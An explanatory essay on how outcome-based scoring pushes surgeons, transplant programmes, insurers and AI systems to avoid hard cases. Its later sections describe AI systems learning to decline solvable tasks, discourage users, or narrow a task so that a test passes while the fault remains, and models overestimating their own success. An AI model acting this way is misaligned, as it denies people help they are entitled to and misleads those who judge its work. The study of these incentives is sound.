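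Suppose the reference population is 80% low-risk, and a hospital has 50 low-risk and 50 high-risk patients. Its low-risk patients get a weight of 1.6 (0.8 ÷ 0.5) and its high-risk patients a weight of 0.4 (0.2 ÷ 0.5). With the same treatment effects as before, its raw total is 10.5 lives, but its weighted score is (50 × 0.01 × 1.6 + 50 × 0.20 × 0.4) ÷ 100, or 4.8 points. The hospital with 80 low-risk and 20 high-risk patients gets the same score.

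The result is an average that does not reward selection, because patients whom the hospital turns away stay in the denominator. The proof assumes that hospitals can treat everyone they want to. If beds are short, heavy weights could lead a hospital to favour a group that gains less. The choice of reference population is also partly political, since it determines whose treatment counts most in the ranking.

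### When the surgeon knows more than the regulator

Unrecorded risk also weakens the total treatment effect as a measure. For example, 20 new patients might look identical in the records, and the regulator might correctly estimate their average risk of death without surgery at 35%. The surgeon, however, can tell that they belong to two groups.

| | Ten unstable patients | Ten stable patients |
|---|---|---|
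| Risk of death without surgery | 60% | 10% |
| Risk of death with surgery | 40% | 12% |
| True benefit of surgery, in points | +20 | −2 |
| Credit to the surgeon (35% minus the risk with surgery) | −5 | +23 |

The surgeon scores best by operating on the ten patients who don't need surgery and refusing the ten who do. This loses 0.2 lives, whereas the right choice would have saved 2.0, so the regret is 2.2 lives.

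Wang and colleagues prove that the average regret per patient is at most 2γ, where γ is the average gap between the regulator's and the provider's predictions of a patient's outcome without treatment. An unrecorded risk therefore causes little regret if it hardly changes that outcome. In this example γ is 0.25, so the limit is 0.5 per patient, or ten lives. The actual regret is much lower here, but the researchers construct a case in which it comes very close to γ.

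It seems obvious that a regulator should use every variable it has, but adding one can make things worse. Suppose the regulator knows only the average untreated risk in this group:

| | Number | Risk without surgery | Risk with surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older patients | 50 | 35% | 10% |
| Young patients, mild disease | 45 | 2% | 1% |
| Young patients, severe disease | 5 | 32% | 15% |

The average risk without surgery is 20%. With surgery, every group's risk is below this baseline, so the surgeon gains by accepting everyone, which is the right decision. If the regulator adjusts for age but still can't see how severe the disease is, the baseline for young patients falls to 5%. Each young patient with severe disease then lowers the surgeon's score by 10 points, whereas the 20% baseline happened to be high enough for the surgeon to gain by accepting them. Refusing all five loses 0.85 lives.

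The stroke data showed a similar pattern. Regret rose from 0.074 when the regulator used one average for everyone to 0.089 when it adjusted for age and sex. Adding variables in order of importance eventually reduced regret substantially, before the regulator had added half of them. A regulator should therefore check how a new variable affects the incentive as well as the accuracy of the predictions.

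The regulator also needs data on untreated outcomes to set its baseline. Clinical trials and records from other places can supply these data if they include the same kinds of patient and if doctors there didn't choose whom to treat by unrecorded signs. A trial that left out the sickest patients would provide no baseline for them. Using the provider's own untreated patients is riskier because the provider can influence the baseline by choosing whom to treat. Suppose half of a surgeon's high-risk patients have a 50% risk of death without surgery and half have a 20% risk, and the records don't distinguish them. If the surgeon declines the sicker half, the regulator will see that 50% of untreated high-risk patients die and will credit the surgeon as if the healthier half had faced that risk too.

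### Counting everyone with the illness

A regulator can avoid estimating untreated outcomes if it also counts what happens to the people a provider declines. The average outcome of all patients equals *V* plus the average outcome if nobody had been treated. The provider can't change that untreated average, so it can improve the overall average only by increasing welfare. Counting all 100 referred patients in the surgical example would therefore remove the reward for declining the high-risk ones.

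Dranove and colleagues used this approach in their research, following every elderly heart-attack patient. To publish such a score, a regulator would need to register everyone with the illness, follow up those who never have an operation, and decide which provider is responsible for each person. This is feasible for heart attacks because nearly all survivors reach a hospital. It is harder for planned surgery because a cardiologist may never refer a patient who seems hopeless.

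The hospital could still influence who counts as ill by diagnosing more mild heart attacks, which would add people who were going to survive. Even a large improvement in bypass surgery would also barely change the overall death rate, because most heart-attack patients never have the operation. Comparing hospitals would still require risk adjustment, since some serve sicker areas, but hospitals could no longer exploit gaps in the adjustment by refusing patients.

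Organ donation has a measure of this type. The *Donation Rate Fact Sheet* from AOPO, the trade body for the American organisations that recover organs from the dead, describes a rate whose denominator is all deceased patients with no medical reason against donation. An organisation that ignores difficult potential donors lowers its own rate. The obvious way to cheat is to rule out more patients on medical grounds.

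The main objection to such broad measures is that they make providers responsible for other people's decisions. Federal regulators also judge organ procurement organisations by how many organs surgeons transplant, and the Association of Organ Procurement Organizations (AOPO) complains that its members don't control whether hospitals accept an organ. AOPO says an organisation below the median on either measure automatically loses its certification.

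### Assigning cases or removing the right to refuse

Random assignment gives providers similar cases on average, even in characteristics that aren't recorded, so a regulator could compare their raw results. The regulator would need a list of who was assigned to each provider and the outcome for everyone on it, including people who never started treatment. If dropouts didn't count, providers could select by discouraging people they expected to do badly. Random assignment didn't stop contractors in Britain's Work Programme from "parking" clients, which means giving little help to those they thought unlikely to find work.

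Chance also leaves some differences between surgeons' caseloads. If a fifth of all patients are high-risk, a surgeon who receives 150 at random will typically get 30 high-risk patients, give or take five.

In surgery, the greater drawback of random assignment is that it gives up good matching between patients and surgeons. In the earlier two-surgeon example, it would give an average combined risk of 12.25 percentage points, compared with 9.5 under the best matching. Randomising only a tenth of cases would keep most of the benefit of matching and give the regulator a sample that nobody had selected. But a surgeon with 150 patients a year would have only 15 in the sample, so the regulator would need many years of data to learn much about deaths.

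Forbidding surgeons from ever refusing to operate would lead to operations on people who are better off without surgery. A more sensible rule would let surgeons choose the treatment but keep the outcome of every patient assigned to them on their record, whether they operated, prescribed drugs or referred the patient to a more skilled colleague. But paying a fee for each success would still reward parking, the neglect of patients who are unlikely to succeed.

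### Auditing refusals

Regulators can also measure refusals directly. Transplant medicine is well suited to this because a central system offers each organ to a hospital and records the reply. UNOS, a nonprofit that helps run the American system, describes one such measure in its *Pre-implementation notice* (2023). The measure, which took effect in July 2023, divides the share of offers a programme accepts by the share expected based on similar offers across the country. The Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Organ Offer Acceptance Rate Ratios* (2023) shows a programme with 193 acceptances against an expected 242. Its ratio of about 0.80 was not low enough to trigger a review.

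At least one hospital has tried to change its behaviour in response. *Advancements in Action*, from the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance, describes a heart programme that set out in 2025 to raise its ratio from 0.73 to above 1.0 within six months. A higher ratio doesn't prove that patients do better, because refusing is sometimes the right decision.

Programmes can also raise the ratio without accepting more organs. They set criteria for the organs each patient may receive and can change them at any time. Suppose a programme is expected to accept 60 of its easier offers and 20 of its harder ones, but accepts 60 and 4. Its ratio is 64 ÷ 80 = 0.80. If it narrows its criteria so that it no longer receives the harder offers, the ratio becomes 60 ÷ 60 = 1.0. Regulators can't simply ban this, because filtering out organs that a hospital would never use saves time. *New Pre-Transplant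 Performance Metric Now in Effect, Offer Acceptance Rate Ratio*, from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees transplants, lists greater use of filters among the measure's aims.

The ratio also has the same weakness as ordinary risk adjustment, because it compares programmes with one another. If every programme refuses a certain kind of usable kidney, refusing it looks normal. In Britain, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Organ Utilisation Report* (2025) partly addresses this by examining how often each centre declined organs that another centre later transplanted. It found continuing variation, especially for livers from donors who had died after their hearts stopped. This test is harder to dismiss, although the organ may have suited the second patient better. It also can't detect usable organs that every centre declined.

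American regulators used to judge transplant programmes on two survival rates after transplant, but now use four measures that include offer acceptance and deaths before transplant (Schnellinger and Shepherd, 2025). A programme that refuses too many organs should see more of its patients die waiting. It could still lower that number by not listing very sick people, because the measure covers only patients on the waiting list.

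A refusal audit for heart surgery would need a record of every referral, the surgeon's decision and the reason for it, and what happened to the patient afterwards. Surgeons could avoid leaving a record by discouraging cardiologists over the telephone before they make a formal referral.

### Paying for the number of transplants

In July 2025, Medicare began a scheme that comes closer to rewarding totals. According to *Increasing Organ Transplant Access Model*, a fact sheet from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, participating kidney transplant hospitals can earn up to 100 points: 60 for the number of transplants, 20 for how often they accept offered kidneys and 20 for how long the transplanted kidneys last. The law firm Benesch reports that a hospital with at least 60 points may earn up to $15,000 per transplant. The largest penalty is $2,000 per transplant, and there were no penalties in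 the first year.

A hospital that turns away a hard case now loses part of its largest score. A quality specialist at UC San Diego Health told UNOS that the hospital needed to be "using as many organs as we possibly can". But the 60 points depend on the number of transplants, so a kidney that gives a patient ten more years counts as much as one that gives two. Hospitals may therefore still prefer simple cases, or accept an organ when the patient would do better to wait for another. The 20 points for kidney survival only partly discourage this.

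Each hospital's target depends on its own past numbers, which avoids comparing large hospitals with small ones. UnityPoint Health (2026), which runs one of the hospitals, objects that the targets ignore the quality of the organs it receives, its short waiting list and its riskier patients. UnityPoint would benefit from easier targets, but a short waiting list does limit how many transplants a hospital can perform.

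The survival measure at first gave hospitals a reason to avoid risky patients, because it didn't adjust for how ill they were. CMS (2025) proposed adjusting it for patient and donor characteristics, such as age, diabetes and kidney function. CMS's *Increasing Organ Transplant Access Performance Year 2 Model Update* (2026) records that the final rule, which applied from July 2026, changed the method of risk adjustment.

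### Paying more than hard cases cost

A regulator can also deliberately overpay for hard cases. In *Optimal risk adjustment of health insurance premiums*, Glazer and McGuire (2000) worked out how this might stop insurers from avoiding sick people. Their starting point is that insurers can select without refusing anyone. An insurer can deter people with diabetes by offering few specialists, and attract healthy people by offering generous general care.

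Ellis (2007) explains the idea in *Risk adjustment in health care markets* with a case in which half of people with diabetes have the diagnosis on record. Healthy people cost $4,000 a year and diabetes adds $6,000 (these figures are invented).

| | Number | Actual cost | Ordinary payment | Glazer and McGuire's payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 100 | $4,000 | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| Diabetes, not recorded | 50 | $10,000 | $6,000 | $4,000 |
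| Diabetes, recorded | 50 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $16,000 |

The ordinary payment is the average cost of everyone with the same record. It gives the insurer a profit of $2,000 on each healthy person and a loss of $4,000 on each person with unrecorded diabetes, so the insurer has a reason to offer few specialists. For each person with recorded diabetes, Glazer and McGuire's method pays the basic $4,000 plus the extra cost of diabetes divided by the share of cases on record, here $6,000 ÷ 0.5 = $12,000. The insurer then breaks even on healthy people and on people with diabetes as a group. Both methods cost $1.4 million in total.

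The method works only if the insurer can't separate people with recorded diabetes from those without a record. Better specialist care attracts both groups, so the gain on one can pay for the loss on the other. An insurer that could direct its advertising or its best service to people with a recorded diagnosis would make $6,000 on each. Larger payments for recorded illness would also increase the profit from the kind of selection that Brown and Duggan found in Medicare Advantage.

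The regulator also has to know what share of cases the records miss. If only one in ten people with diabetes had it on record, the payment for each recorded case would be $64,000. Ellis notes that even for serious permanent conditions such as diabetes or multiple sclerosis, fewer than 75% of people with a diagnosis in one year have it recorded again the next. Overpayment also makes upcoding more tempting. In the example, adding a diabetes diagnosis brings in $4,000 under the ordinary method and $12,000 under Glazer and McGuire's.

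Chan (2026), in *Dynamic Risk Adjustment in Markets with Persistent Risk and Manipulable Signals*, extends the theory to illnesses that last for years. If an insurer prevents a member's illness from getting worse, an annual recalculation may cut its payment, which in effect taxes prevention. Chan also finds that a more accurate formula for predicting costs can leave people worse off. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026) looks for such problems in advance by letting simulated providers try to exploit a payment rule. This method can reveal only the kinds of gaming that the simulated providers are able to attempt.

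A report card can give surgeons extra credit, rather than extra money, for treating high-risk patients, and the total treatment effect already does. It counts each high-risk patient in the surgical example as 0.35 expected deaths, while ordinary adjustment counts 0.15. The frail patients described earlier, who had a 25% risk with surgery, hurt a surgeon's score under ordinary adjustment, but each one improves the total when measured against 35%. Dividing actual deaths by expected deaths would still reward refusing these patients, because the ratio would be 3.8 ÷ 8.6 = 0.44 if the surgeon accepted everyone and only 1.3 ÷ 5.1 = 0.25 if the surgeon refused the frail patients.

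### Private feedback

The remaining option is to lower the stakes by showing surgeons their results without publishing them. This requires the same data as a public report card. Surgeons can still record patients as sicker than they are, but they have less reason to. The evidence from Pennsylvania and Michigan, described earlier, suggests they may also have less reason to select patients.

But keeping results private may remove some of the pressure to improve. That pressure may have helped New York's low-rated hospitals cut their death rates. Patients would also lose the chance to use the results to choose a better surgeon, even if few have done so.

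Confidential scores can become public, as happened when newspapers forced the release of surgeons' scores in New York and Britain. A surgeon who expects this to happen again may act as if the scores were already public. A hospital could also recreate the pressure to avoid high-risk patients by using confidential scores to decide whom to promote or dismiss.

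## When would an AI system trained on outcomes learn to avoid hard cases?

An AI system can improve its score by avoiding hard cases only if it can keep them off its record, either by declining them or by influencing which cases it receives. If a developer assigns it 100 tasks and counts every unfinished task as a failure, it can raise its score only by completing more of them.

The reward determines whether training favours declining hard cases. In a hypothetical example, a company trains a system to repair software faults and gives it 100 faults. The system has a 95% chance of repairing each of 50 easy faults, a 60% chance with each of 30 medium ones and a 30% chance with each of 20 hard ones. If it attempts all 100, it repairs 71.5 on average.

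### How the penalty for failure sets the threshold

Suppose the system earns 1 for a successful repair, loses *L* for a failed one and gets 0 for declining. If its chance of success is *p*, the average reward for an attempt is:

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *L* = *p*(1 + *L*) − *L*

Attempting beats declining when this is above zero, which means when *p* is greater than *L* / (1 + *L*).

| Penalty *L* | Attempts a fault if its chance of success is above | Coverage | Average repairs | Average failed attempts | Success rate on attempted faults |
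|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 71.5 | 28.5 | 71.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 65.5 | 14.5 | 81.9% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% | 47.5 | 2.5 | 95.0% |

Without a penalty for failure, a failed attempt scores no lower than declining, so training never favours declining. With a penalty of 3, an attempt at a medium fault scores 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 on average, so training favours declining it.

Rewarding a system for declining cases has the same effect as penalizing it for failures. If a company counts each fault handed to a person as half a success, the system scores higher by handing over any fault it has less than a 50% chance of repairing, even if failures carry no penalty.

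Limited time can also lead to selection, even when failures carry no penalty. If the system can attempt only 50 of the 100 faults, each hard one it takes displaces an easy one, and the average reward for that attempt falls from 0.95 to 0.30. A surgeon with a waiting list is in a similar position. Choosing the easy faults produces the most repairs, but it may not do the most good if customers could have fixed those faults themselves.

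The system doesn't have to calculate *p* to follow the rule, but it must sometimes decline during training, or training can't reinforce declining. Its inputs must also differ between hard and easy faults. If all 100 faults looked alike, every attempt would have a 71.5% chance of success. The system would then attempt everything with a penalty of 1 and decline everything, including the 50 easy faults, with a penalty of 3.

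An incentive also has to enter an AI system's decisions to have any effect, as *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) points out for agents in general. A customer's payment to the company for each repair doesn't change how the system behaves unless the company uses it in training, in the system's instructions or in choosing which version to sell. In Su's test of two language models on 60 tasks, describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success.

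### Scoring only the accepted cases

The pressure to decline is much stronger if the score is the success rate among accepted cases. Accepting another case raises that rate only if the case is more likely to succeed than the current average. The repair system scores 71.5% if it accepts everything, 81.9% if it declines the hard faults and 95% if it declines the medium ones too. If one of the easy faults had a 99% chance of success, the system would score best by accepting only that fault.

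Judging a health care provider by the average outcome of the patients it treats gives it an incentive to avoid hard cases. Wang and colleagues write that their analysis applies wherever the agent being judged controls which cases it treats.

A minimum coverage requirement would limit the damage. If the system had to accept at least 80 faults, it could drop only the 20 hard ones.

### Systems designed to decline

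Researchers have studied deliberate declining for decades, mostly in classifiers, which are systems that assign each case to a category. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) traces the standard approach to a 1970 paper by Chow. In this approach, a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and declining counts as a smaller loss, *c*. The classifier should decline when its expected loss from answering is greater than *c*, so it should answer when its chance of being right is above 1 − *c*. This is the same rule as before, with *c* = 1 / (1 + *L*). For example, a penalty of 3 corresponds to a *c* of 0.25, and both give a threshold of 75%.

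The penalty for declining can also vary from case to case, as in the version of Chow's rule given in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). A developer could set a high penalty where nobody else is available to help. With a penalty of 0.8, for example, the repair system would attempt anything with more than a 20% chance of success, including the hard faults.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe selective classification, in which a classifier can decline cases, as essentially trading coverage for accuracy. A developer can manage this trade-off by setting a penalty for declining, requiring a minimum coverage, or maximizing coverage under a limit on the error rate. Franc and colleagues proved that all three lead to the same kind of policy, which accepts cases below some level of risk and declines those above it.

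The best policy may randomly accept some cases at the threshold and reject others. If the repair system is allowed to fail on at most 10% of the faults it accepts, it can take all 50 easy ones and about eight of the 30 medium ones. It then accepts each medium fault with a probability of about 28%, and its coverage is 58%.

A system can easily achieve a low error rate by answering very few cases, so researchers often plot the error rate at every level of coverage. In the example, the error rate is 5% at 50% coverage, 18% at 80% and 28.5% at 100%. A system that declined faults at random would have an error rate of 28.5% at every level. The difference between the two curves measures how well the system identifies its own likely failures, which a single success rate can't show.

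*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimates of *p* contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different categories. A system that underestimates its chances with one type of case will turn away too many cases of that type, even if its reward is well designed.

Declining is more useful if someone else takes the case. *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees* describes medical software that gives guidance on "easy" cases and passes difficult ones to a human expert. But an ordinary selective classifier receives the same penalty for declining whether the expert is good or bad.

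A method called learning to defer corrects this by penalizing the system for the human's mistakes when it defers, as well as for its own when it answers. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing the method. The best policy is to defer when the human is more likely to be right than the system, as *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) explains. The human can be more likely to be right even when the system is excellent, because the human may have information that the system lacks, for instance from talking to the customer.

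Suppose an engineer can repair 90% of the easy faults, 80% of the medium ones and 50% of the hard ones. The system should keep the easy faults and defer the rest to the engineer. Together they would repair 81.5 faults on average, compared with 71.5 for the system alone and 79 for the engineer alone.

Learning to defer resembles the proposal to keep every assigned patient on a surgeon's record, whoever ends up treating them. The system gains nothing by passing a hard case to someone who will do worse. But the basic version doesn't account for the human's time, so it would send every case to an engineer who was slightly better at everything. The developer also needs realistic data on the human's performance. An engineer who repairs 80% of medium faults in a quiet trial may repair a much smaller share when the system sends 50 cases at once.

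### What happens when a baseline is subtracted?

Developers often subtract a number called a baseline from each reward to make training less noisy. The baseline can vary by case, such as being higher for easy cases. This resembles risk adjustment, but its effect on selection depends on whether the developer also subtracts the baseline when the system declines a case.

The table shows the average reward for a medium fault when failures carry no penalty. The baseline is 0.70, the success rate of a typical competing system on such faults.

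| | Attempt | Decline | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 0.60 | 0 | Attempt |
| Baseline subtracted from both | −0.10 | −0.70 | Attempt |
| Baseline subtracted only from attempts | −0.10 | 0 | Decline |

Subtracting the same number from the reward for every action leaves the differences between rewards unchanged, so the best policy stays the same. Subtracting it only from attempts changes the rule from "attempt if the reward is above zero" to "attempt if the reward is above the baseline". In the example, the system would decline a fault it had a 60% chance of repairing, only because a competitor would have had a 70% chance. Ordinary risk adjustment gives a below-average surgeon the same incentive to decline cases.

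Subtracting a baseline only from accepted cases is right if the baseline is the outcome the case would have had if the system had declined it. If the engineer would take any fault the system declined, the baseline for a medium fault is 0.80 and the system should decline it. This gives the same choices as learning to defer, and the total treatment effect is based on the same principle. If nobody else would take the fault, the baseline should be zero.

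A developer could accidentally train the system to maximize its success rate among accepted cases by using the wrong baseline. Suppose the training program discards declined cases and compares each attempt with the average reward of all accepted cases, which starts at 0.715. Attempts at medium and hard faults earn less than this on average, so training makes the system less likely to accept them. As it accepts fewer, the average rises towards 0.95. If some easy faults are slightly harder than others, attempts at them now earn less than the average, so training starts to discourage the system from accepting them too.

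### Avoiding cases without declining them

A system with no option to decline hard cases may still be able to avoid them by discouraging users, for example by asking for so many log files that some give up. If half the customers with hard faults left and the company didn't count them, the success rate would rise from 71.5% to 76.1% (68.5 repairs out of 90), with three fewer repairs. A penalty for failure could produce the same behaviour. With a penalty of 1, an attempt at a hard fault earns −0.4 on average, while an abandoned case earns 0.

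A system can also avoid a hard case by narrowing the task. For example, a customer asks why a program keeps crashing, and the system offers to fix only the file mentioned in the error message. The repair may pass its test and count as a success even though the program still crashes.

A system that gives advice could also favour the option whose success is easiest to show. If the company checks after a week whether a complaint is closed, a refund may score better than a repair that takes a month, even if the customer would prefer the repair. Counting refusals would not reveal this behaviour, and each response might look reasonable on its own.

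Training can teach an AI system to avoid hard cases without any plan to do so, if the system sometimes avoids them by chance and this raises its reward. When the benefit comes later, as when frustrated users with hard cases stop coming back, the reward for the current case won't include it.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a news service whose software is scored on how accurately it predicts what users will click. The software can raise its score by making better predictions, but if some types of user are easier to predict than others, it can also do so by driving the rest away. A system trained only on immediate results would normally not learn to do this. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive "hidden" and warn that a change in the training method can reveal it to the system.

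Population-based training runs many copies of a system side by side and regularly replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. In a test with one simple game, an action called "cooperate" lowered the learner's score by half a point immediately but added a full point in the next round. Ordinary learners trained only on the current round almost never learned to cooperate. With population-based training and large populations, they often did, because versions that happened to cooperate scored higher and the training method copied them.

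In a simulated news service, population-based training made predictions more accurate but also changed the mix of users faster. The faster change appeared only among systems with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weaker systems could not exploit changes in the user mix. Moving learners between separate copies of the simulation, so that they couldn't benefit from their own earlier actions, prevented this problem well in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

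Even without copying the best versions, a common learning method called Q-learning settled on cooperating in three of five runs of the game, although it was meant to account for only the current round.

These were small simulations, and the researchers built the news service so that users' interest in the top article affected how often they visited. The results show that a training method can exploit this link between articles and visits, but not how often real services have one.

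### Selection by developers

Developers can produce the same effect when they choose which version of a system to keep. Suppose a company trains three versions of the repair system. One attempts every fault, one declines the hard faults, and one accepts only the easy ones. If the company keeps the version with the highest success rate on accepted faults, it will choose the third, even if training never rewarded any version for declining.

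Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that developers in effect optimise test scores throughout their work, including when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. A scoring rule can therefore shape a system's behaviour even if developers never use it as a training reward.

Filtering the training data can also teach a system to avoid hard cases. Suppose the repair system at first declines 10% of faults of every kind. The developer removes the failed attempts from its records and trains the next version to imitate the rest. Of 100 hard faults, the system declines ten and repairs 27 of the other 90, so declines make up 10 of the 37 remaining records, or 27%. If the developer repeats this twice more and each version copies its examples exactly, the system will decline 80% of hard faults, 34% of medium ones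 and 11% of easy ones.

In this example, discarding failures while keeping declines had much the same effect as penalising failure, which the developer never did. Discarding the declines too would stop the drift, but it would also remove any examples of declining for good reasons.

A developer may instead remove the hardest cases from training because the system never solves them and so has no successes to learn from. The system then gets less practice on the cases where it is weakest, but this doesn't teach it to decline them.

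### The opposite pressure from tests

Many tests of language models instead discourage avoiding hard questions, because they treat "I don't know" as a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. When a test gives no credit for it, the penalty *L* is zero, so a model should always guess, however small its chance of being right.

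These tests are an example of assigned cases that all count, so a model can't improve its accuracy by avoiding hard questions. For the same reason, it gains nothing by admitting that it can't answer one.

Kalai and colleagues' 2026 paper shows how this could affect a developer's choices. The researchers had models answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. The table gives the results for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The last two rows follow from the first two.

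| | Normal answers | Abstains if its answers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, as a share of all questions | 71% | 61% |
| Average score with 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 28% | 9% |
| Correct answers, as a share of questions answered | 72% | 87% |

A developer judged on accuracy would reject the change because it lowers accuracy by ten percentage points, but one judged on the share of answered questions that are correct would welcome it and would have reason to make the model abstain even more. The change also improves the score that subtracts a point for each error, but under that score, abstaining lowers the expected result when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right.

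Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. The model could then guess when errors are harmless and abstain when they would do harm. Developers can also train this behaviour directly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for abstaining shifts the balance between accuracy and wrong answers.

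A system trained and tested only on whether it passes or fails assigned tasks will probably attempt too many of them. A system is more likely to avoid hard cases if its developer penalises failures, leaves declined cases out of the score or gives credit for handing them over. The same system may face both pressures if its developer trains it to answer every test question and a business later adjusts it to raise the success rate the business advertises.

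### When is declining harmful?

A high success rate on accepted cases can't show whether declining the others helped, because that depends on what happened to the declined cases. In the table, the repair system always accepts the 50 easy faults, and only the treatment of the other 50 differs.

| What happens to the medium and hard faults | Average repairs among these 50 | Average repairs among all 100 | System's success rate on faults it accepts |
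|---|---|---|---|
| The system attempts them | 24 | 71.5 | 71.5% |
| It passes them to the skilled engineer | 34 | 81.5 | 95% |
| It passes them to an overloaded help desk that repairs 30% | 15 | 62.5 | 95% |
| Nobody attempts them | 0 | 47.5 | 95% |

Passing these faults to the engineer is the best choice. Passing them to the help desk is harmful overall because the help desk handles the medium faults worse than the system does, though the two do equally well on the hard ones.

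Leaving a fault alone may still be right if a failed repair would do damage. Suppose nobody else is available and a failed repair does as much harm as a successful one does good. Attempting the 30 medium faults would be worthwhile, with 18 successes and 12 failures, but attempting the 20 hard ones would produce 6 successes and 14 failures, so the system should decline them.

The penalty in the reward should therefore match the real harm. Suppose a failed repair wastes only a few minutes, but the developer sets the penalty at 3, perhaps just to make the system careful. The system will then learn to turn away all 50 medium and hard faults, 24 of which it could have repaired.

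A developer could check whether a system is declining the right cases by making it attempt a random sample of the declined cases where failure would be safe, and tracking what happens to the rest. If the system often succeeds on the sample while the other customers get no help, it is declining too many cases. This check would still miss customers whom the system had quietly discouraged. A system that plainly says it can't repair a fault at least leaves the customer free to look for help elsewhere.

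## What do experiments show about how language models choose which tasks to attempt?

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can pick easy tasks only if it can roughly predict which ones it is likely to fail. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to estimate their chances on 1,140 short programming tasks before trying them. Every model overestimated how many it would solve, but most ranked the tasks better than chance, tending to give higher estimates to those they could solve. In the terms used earlier for surgical risk models, their predictions had some discrimination but poor calibration. Newer and larger models were not generally better at ranking, although successive Claude models seemed to improve.

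A later study, *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), found the same overconfidence on longer tasks, such as configuring a server or repairing a code repository. Each model saw only a task's description before estimating its own chance of success. GLM-5.2, a strong model that anyone can download, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. Two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and the small model Qwen3.5-9B in none, yet both had predicted an 88% chance. Neither study tested the strongest commercial models of late 2026, which may judge their chances better.

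Models don't always get better at predicting whether they will succeed once they have started a task. Barkan and colleagues had ten models fix bugs in real software projects and asked them to re-estimate their chance of success after every step. Only four were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than at the start, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Such an agent might decline some hard tasks at the outset but fail to notice when a task it had accepted was going badly.

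### Learning to turn down contracts

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models would use their predictions to turn work down. They offered each model 512 different sequences of nine programming contracts. A model earned $1 for a correct program, lost $1 for a faulty one and got nothing for declining. Half of the contracts used tasks that all the models had solved in earlier tests, and half used tasks that all of them had failed. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The researchers told the model the result of each contract it accepted and kept the whole history in the conversation.

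Some models, such as GPT-4.1, hardly changed their acceptance rate over the nine contracts, and GPT-4.1's average profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, was accepting only about half of the contracts by the fifth, and its profits rose. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable.

Most of this gain came from declining more contracts, since the models became only slightly better at telling good contracts from bad ones. Declining more helped because the models could already rank the contracts to some extent. Declining at random would not have helped, because half of the remaining contracts would still have failed.

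Suppose a model accepts 93 of 100 contracts, 49 that it can complete and 44 that it can't, and earns $5. If it keeps only the 50 it rates highest, it might complete 35 and fail 15, earning $20. It earns more without having become any better at judging contracts, and it turns away 14 more that it could have completed.

All the models continued to overestimate their chances of success, but they were also risk-averse. They tended to decline contracts when they put those chances only slightly above 50%, which partly made up for their overconfidence.

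The models learned within a conversation and weren't retrained, so they would start a new conversation without that experience. Their instructions were also to maximise profit, decline contracts they weren't confident about and treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. The experiment shows that some models can become more selective when they see their own record, but not that training on outcomes would have the same effect.

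### What happens when abstaining has its own reward?

Training experiments address that question more directly. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model on factual questions, giving 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining (saying "I don't know"). The second column below gives the chance of success above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining, by the acceptance rule described earlier. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

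| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Success rate on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 53% |
| −1, the same as a wrong answer | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 68% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 76% |

Raising the reward for declining from −0.5 to 0 removed many wrong answers and few correct ones. Raising it again to +0.5 reduced correct answers by 6.1 points and wrong answers by only 3.6 points. This follows from the rule, because the higher reward makes it worth declining questions with a 50% to 75% chance of success, most of which the model would get right. The version trained with the +0.5 reward has the highest success rate on answered questions but gives the fewest correct answers of the four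 trained versions.

Other models responded very differently to similar rewards. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on questions from medical entrance exams. With a reward of 0 for abstaining, one abstained on 16% of questions and the other, Granite, on 78%. With a reward of 0.3, the first abstained on 41% and Granite on all of them, even though Granite had answered 47% correctly before training. The test set had only about 100 questions, but chance is unlikely to explain differences this large.

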